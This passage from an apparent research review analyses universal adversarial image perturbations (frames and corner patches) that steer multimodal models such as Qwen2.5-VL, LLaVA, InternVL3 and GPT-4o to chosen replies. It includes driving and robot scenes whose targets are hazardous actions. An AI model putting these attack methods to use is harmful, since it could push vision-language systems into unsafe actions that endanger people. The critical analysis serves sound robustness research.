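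In one of those two cases, the picture was a screenshot of code. Qwen2.5-VL-3B described it as a web browser and included the attacker's web address in its reply. The reply also contained other text, so even this case would fail an exact-match test.

The low success rate doesn't show that universal attacks are weak in general. Liu and Lao first optimised an image to produce the phrase, then used a ready-made generator to turn that image into faint noise. They think this second step lost much of the exact wording. Li's group instead optimised the final pattern directly against the model. But an attack can clearly change most replies without letting the attacker control their content, so a success rate that counts any change is a poor measure of control.

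### How many answers one frame can control

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL with the 6-pixel frame. The third column gives the score for a perturbation that produced the same target for every image.

| Number of targets | Held-out images answered as chosen | Score for one fixed answer | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 77% | 33% | 60 |
| 4 | 61% | 25% | 80 |
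| 5 | 66% | 20% | 100 |
| 9 | 31% | 11% | 180 |

Every score is well above the fixed-answer baseline, so the same frame produces different answers for different kinds of image. With nine targets, LLaVA reached 42% and InternVL3 48%.

The score is higher for five targets than for four, but the difference is probably noise. At 66% on 100 images, sampling error alone is nearly five percentage points, and the choice of classes and target words adds more variation. For LLaVA with two targets and a 6-pixel frame, Li and colleagues report 95% in one experiment and 85% in another.

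Multiplying the success rate by the number of targets gives a rough count of how many classes the attacker controls. For Qwen2.5-VL, this is 1.9 classes with two targets, 3.3 with five and 2.8 with nine. For LLaVA, it rises only from 3.2 with five targets to 3.8 with nine, and for InternVL3 from 4.0 to 4.3. Using more than five targets therefore gained the attacker little, though a better search might let the attacker control more classes.

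### Frame against corners

The frame has 7,056 adjustable pixels and the corners have 1,600, so the frame should do better if the number of adjustable pixels limits the attack. With eight targets, the corner attack's success rate fell to 0% on both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the corners having fewer pixels.

But a perturbation that always produced the same one of the eight targets would score 12.5%. The corner attack scored 0% even on the training images, so the search must have failed altogether. We can't tell from this whether 1,600 pixels are too few to control eight answers.

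The group also varied the size of both regions. The table shows the success rates for eight targets on held-out images, ordered by the number of pixels replaced.

| Region | Pixels replaced | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners, 20 pixels wide | 1,600 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Corners, 30 pixels wide | 3,600 | 37% | 33% | 54% |
| Frame, 4 pixels wide | 4,736 | 22% | 16% | 29% |
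| Corners, 40 pixels wide | 6,400 | 51% | 58% | 69% |
| Frame, 6 pixels wide | 7,056 | 41% | 26% | 61% |
| Frame, 8 pixels wide | 9,344 | 56% | 43% | 59% |

For either shape, a larger area usually gives the attacker more control. Shape matters too. The 30-pixel corners did better than the 4-pixel frame on all three models with two, four and six targets, although they had about a quarter fewer pixels. The 40-pixel corners also did better than the 6-pixel frame in every case.

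One possible reason is that these models cut an image into small square patches before processing it. A large corner fills several patches completely, whereas a thin frame covers only a strip of each patch it touches. Li and colleagues suggest that corner patches are effective with few targets because their pixels are concentrated in one place. The number of pixels alone is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can control.

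### Longer answers

The targets can also be whole sentences. With two ten-word targets, the frame produced the exact sentence for 83% of held-out images, averaged over the three models. With two fifteen-word targets, the rate was 78% for Qwen2.5-VL and 83% for InternVL3. With five four-word targets, the average was 54%.

In Fort's experiments on language models, the total number of tokens that a perturbation could control stayed roughly the same, however many passages shared it. In these multimodal experiments, two fifteen-word answers (30 words in all) were easier to produce than five four-word answers (20 words). Adding more answers to choose between seems to increase the difficulty more than making each answer longer.

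This is likely because ordinary sentences need less control than Fort's random tokens, as they did in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that when Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3 gets a word wrong early in a reply, the following words are more likely to be wrong too. The frame may mainly need to make the model start the right sentence for each kind of image.

### A large shift and a small deflection

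Zhang, Benz and colleagues had found that a targeted universal perturbation dominates the image it is added to, which seems to imply that every image should get the same answer. Li and colleagues propose that answers can still differ because the perturbation moves every image to a distant part of the model's feature space (the space of the lists of numbers it computes from its inputs), where each image's own content shifts its position slightly and this small shift determines the answer.

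Suppose the frame around a black picture gives the targets "crayfish" and "promontory" logits of 20.0 and 20.1, and gives every other word a much lower logit. The model then answers "crayfish" for a picture whose content adds 0.5 to that logit, and "promontory" for one whose content adds 0.5 to the other. The picture's content determines which target the model outputs, even though the frame contributes nearly all of both logits.

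The explanation rests on a first-order expansion, which treats the model as linear near the perturbation. Let φ(P) be the features for the perturbation alone, J the Jacobian of the features at that point, v a direction representing an image's content, and α the strength of that content. Then

φ(P + αv) ≈ φ(P) + αJv.

The first term is the shared shift, and the second is the deflection. In a nonlinear model, J changes with P, so the attacker can look for a P at which J turns the differences between pedestrians and road signs into differences between the two chosen answers.

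### What the feature plots support

To test this idea, Li and colleagues made a perturbation for LLaVA using 20 images from each of five ImageNet classes, with a one-word target for each class. They took the features from the layer before the model's output and reduced them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

The features of the perturbed images formed a compact group far from those of the clean images. Within that group, the five classes formed separate clusters, and the model had high confidence in the right target for each cluster. The ICML version extends the analysis to all three models, with two to nine classes. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. The average similarity within each cluster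 was at least 0.95, while the similarity between clean and perturbed images was strongly negative.

The negative values are partly a result of PCA, which normally begins by subtracting the average of all the data. If there are equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, this puts the averages of the two groups exactly opposite each other, however close they were before. Strongly negative similarity between individual images still shows that the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them, but it doesn't show that the perturbation reverses the images' original features.

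The clusters are also weaker evidence for the mechanism than they look. The model computes its output from these features in one final, roughly linear step, so images that receive different answers must have different features. Any successful attack of this kind would therefore separate the classes there. Plots from earlier layers would be more informative, because they could show whether the original differences between the classes survive the shift or the model creates new ones later.

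### How accurate is the linear approximation?

Li and colleagues measured the error of the expansion by increasing α step by step and comparing the model's true features with those the formula predicted. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two, divided by the length of the true features.

For InternVL3, the relative error was at most 0.03 for α up to 1, and 0.16 at α = 2. For Qwen2.5-VL, it reached 0.85 at α = 50, where the true and predicted features had a cosine similarity of 0.64. They kept raising α until a loss they tracked fell substantially, so the larger values matter too. They conclude that the approximation is accurate for small changes and gives only "qualitative guidance" for larger ones.

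Small errors don't necessarily mean that the deflections were predicted well, because both the true and the predicted features include the shared shift φ(P), which is supposed to be much larger than the deflection. If the deflection were only 3% as long as the shift, a prediction that left it out entirely would have a relative error of about 0.03. A better test would subtract φ(P) from both sets of features and compare only the deflections, since those determine which answer an image gets.

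The expansion helps explain how one pattern can have different effects on different images, but the measurements don't show that it accurately describes a real photograph inside the frame. The large errors on Qwen2.5-VL suggest that nonlinear effects matter there.

### A limit that no shared perturbation can exceed

The ICML version also proves a condition under which the attack is impossible. It uses the encoder's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs:

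‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

Suppose that the chosen answers require the features of images x₁ and x₂ to end up at least a distance D apart. No shared perturbation can achieve this if

D / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ > L.

This is because P cancels when we subtract one altered image from the other, so the images are as far apart after the perturbation as before. Their features can therefore never be more than L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ apart. For example, if two images are 10 units apart and L is 3, no choice of P can push their features more than 30 units apart.

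The theorem is consistent with Fort's finding that he couldn't send copies of one image to different labels when the copies differed only by very faint noise. It also suggests that an attacker will find it harder to get different answers for two nearly identical views of a street than for a street and a kitchen.

But the condition is only necessary, so a suitable perturbation may not exist even when the required spreading is below L. One example is the label swap that no shared perturbation could achieve in a linear classifier. The two images had a-minus-b scores of 2 and −0.5, a gap of 2.5. Scores of −1 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5, would have swapped the labels, so the swap required less spreading than the classifier already produced.

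The bound may also be far from a real model's behavior. L is the most that the model stretches the distance between any two inputs, and it may never stretch the distance between the two images in question that much. A successful attack proves that the condition holds for those images, but meeting the condition is little evidence that a search will succeed.

### The two parts of the search

The search minimises the cross-entropy between the model's reply and the target for each image's class. Li and colleagues add two things to this standard method.

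First, they adjust the rescaled pixel values that the model receives after preprocessing, not the original ones, and afterwards convert the result back into pixels. Without this change of variables, success on held-out images fell by an average of 49.5 percentage points across the three models, both regions, and two and five targets.

The second addition is a margin loss. During the search, the model often became confident in all the targets at once, and sometimes mixed words from different ones. For an image of class c, the extra loss is the average, over the other targets i, of

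max(0, m − p_c + p_i),

where p_c is the probability of the correct target, p_i that of another target, and m the required margin. The term is zero once the correct target leads every other one by at least m. It made almost no difference with two targets. With five, it added about 6 points for the frame, and about 5 when averaged over both regions.

The change of variables helped much more on some models than on others. Without it, the average success rate fell from 75% to 15% on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and from 90% to 62% on InternVL3. As a baseline, Li and colleagues adapted an earlier attack that had neither addition. It averaged 81% on InternVL3, so that model was vulnerable even to a simpler method.

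They say that the loss is smoother and has fewer local optima after normalisation. Normalisation usually just subtracts a constant from each colour value and divides by another. If that is all the preprocessing does, each pattern of pixels corresponds to one pattern of normalised values with the same loss, so the number of local optima can't change.

The step size does change. The usual divisors are about a quarter of the full pixel range, so a step of 0.01 in normalised values moves a pixel about a quarter as far as a step of 0.01 in pixel values. Much of the 49.5-point difference could come from a learning rate that suits one version of the search better than the other. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each version.

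### Driving and robot scenes

ImageNet classes are broad, but a driving attack must distinguish one junction from another, so Li and colleagues built a dataset, RIST, from real videos. It has 15 driving sequences with five scenes each and 13 robot sequences with two scenes each. Every scene has ten similar frames. They used five to make the perturbation and the other five to test it.

For each scene, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to choose the driving or robot action most likely to cause a safety hazard, and used that action as the target. In one example, the attack is meant to make a robot grasp a knife when it sees one and throw it when a person comes into view.

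On average across the three models, the perturbations produced the chosen answer on 72% of held-out robot images and 62% of held-out driving images. Always giving the same answer would score 50% and 20%, respectively, so the driving result is more impressive. On InternVL3, the perturbations succeeded on 100% of training images in both settings, but on only 73% of held-out robot images and 61% of held-out driving images.

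This drop is large given how similar the two sets of images are. Both come from the same few moments of the same video, so a held-out frame shows the same junction from nearly the same place. The test doesn't show whether a perturbation would still work at that junction on another day, in other weather or with different traffic. In practice, an attacker would need footage of the places the car was going to pass.

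More training images would probably help. For LLaVA on ImageNet with two targets, increasing the number of training images from 10 to 50 per class raised the frame attack's success rate on held-out images from 10% to 95%. Even with 10 per class, the attack succeeded on all the training images.

Li and colleagues also showed the models one image at a time. No car or robot acted on the answers, and a mistake didn't change what the model saw next. The first version's title refers to a "decision chain", but the ICML version describes the experiments better by calling the decisions "stateless", meaning that each one depends only on the current image. The models were given only a general request to describe the image, whereas a driving system would give more specific instructions and might reject a reply in the wrong format.

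### Other prompts, models and conditions

The main experiments used the same prompt throughout. Li and colleagues also made perturbations with 50 prompts and tested them with ten new ones, such as "What colors dominate the image?" This experiment apparently used only two targets. The average success rate on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 was 74% for the frame and 94% for the corners, but on LLaVA it was only about 15%.

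LLaVA is the oldest of the three models, so the more capable models weren't more resistant here. The group suggests that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 are more vulnerable because their training adjusted the vision and language parts together, while LLaVA's vision part stayed fixed. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

A perturbation made for one of the three models did not work on the others, so an attacker currently needs the weights of the exact model in use. The experiments used only digital images. Lighting, blur and focus would affect a frame fixed to a real camera, and Li and colleagues leave these problems for future work. They also don't say what the frame does to scenes outside the chosen classes. The search does not constrain the results for those scenes, although a car would encounter many of them.

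No one else appears to have published a replication of the attack or a defence designed against it. The simplest defence would be to crop the image. Cropping 2% from each side would remove the whole 6-pixel frame, and cropping 7% would remove the standard corner patches. An attacker who expected this could place the pattern further in, where it would cover more of the scene.

Liu and Lao found a possible clue to a more general defence. The replies of BLIP-2, one of their four models, showed no measurable change in any of 2,205 pairs, while the other three models were disturbed in at least 98.6% of theirs. BLIP-2 halves the image's width and height and then compresses it into 32 lists of numbers before the language model receives it. This may remove faint noise, or the generator that made the noise may have been unsuited to BLIP-2. Liu and Lao propose an experiment to separate these explanations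 but haven't run it. Even if the compression does remove faint noise, a bold frame might still get through.

### Closed models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, used several open image encoders to make perturbations and tested the perturbations on commercial models whose weights are secret. They designed each perturbation to make a model describe any image as if it showed one target picture, such as a picture of a cat.

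They used 100 target pictures. They made each perturbation from 20 images, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and tested it on 30 others. The table gives the success rates in their main comparison. In an appendix, they also test newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

| Model | Images used to make the perturbation | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75.5% | 56.7% |
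| Claude | 25.0% | 15.9% |

These figures can't be compared directly with an exact-match rate. The tested model described both the altered image and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if the two descriptions had a similarity score above 0.3. On GPT-4o, 52.0% of the descriptions of held-out images contained at least one of three keywords for the target, but only 9.9% contained all three.

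As with the driving scenes, the number of training images mattered. With two training images, the perturbation worked on GPT-4o for 95% of those images but 9% of held-out ones. With 20, success on held-out images rose to 61.7%. Lu and colleagues also found that starting from a pattern learned from many targets made the search for each new target much faster. Fifty rounds from this pattern gave slightly better results than 300 rounds from zero.

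The attack shows that a universal perturbation can push closed models towards a chosen subject without access to their weights, but not that one perturbation can push them towards different answers for different scenes. To do that, the perturbation would have to reproduce the small deflections as well as the large shift on a model the attacker has never seen. The semantic-aware perturbations didn't transfer even between open models, which suggests that this would be difficult.

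### Attacks with several objectives

Other recent attacks also pursue several objectives at once, but the objectives are the same for every image. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks driving networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and speed commands. It looks for one faint pattern per driving video that would disturb both commands throughout the video.

UniAda adjusts the weights of the two losses at every step so that both objectives improve at a similar rate, since a simple sum could let one dominate the search. In tests on 14 urban driving videos, the average steering error ranged from about 3.5 to 29 degrees across three networks, and the average speed error from 11 to 22 km/h. These are errors in the commands predicted for recorded images. No car followed the commands, so they didn't affect later images.

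In UniAda, the attacker can try to make the car steer right and speed up, but the goal is the same for every image. Even a linear model would allow this. To make the car turn right at one junction and left at the next, the attacker would need a perturbation whose effect depends on the scene.

A model may receive several images in one prompt, and an attacker may control only some of them, for example by placing an advertisement on a web page. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) learns a small, fixed set of perturbations and adds each one to a different image in the prompt. One part of the loss favors perturbations that increase the model's attention to the altered images when it processes the unaltered ones, so that the disturbance spreads. Another part makes the attack depend less on the order of the images.

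Ishmam and colleagues made their perturbations on one model and report that they also work on others, unlike those of Li's group. But Ishmam's group only tries to make the model answer wrongly, without choosing the answer. Among universal perturbations for image classifiers, untargeted ones also worked better across models than targeted ones. The more precisely an attacker specifies the answers, the more the perturbation seems to depend on the details of one model.
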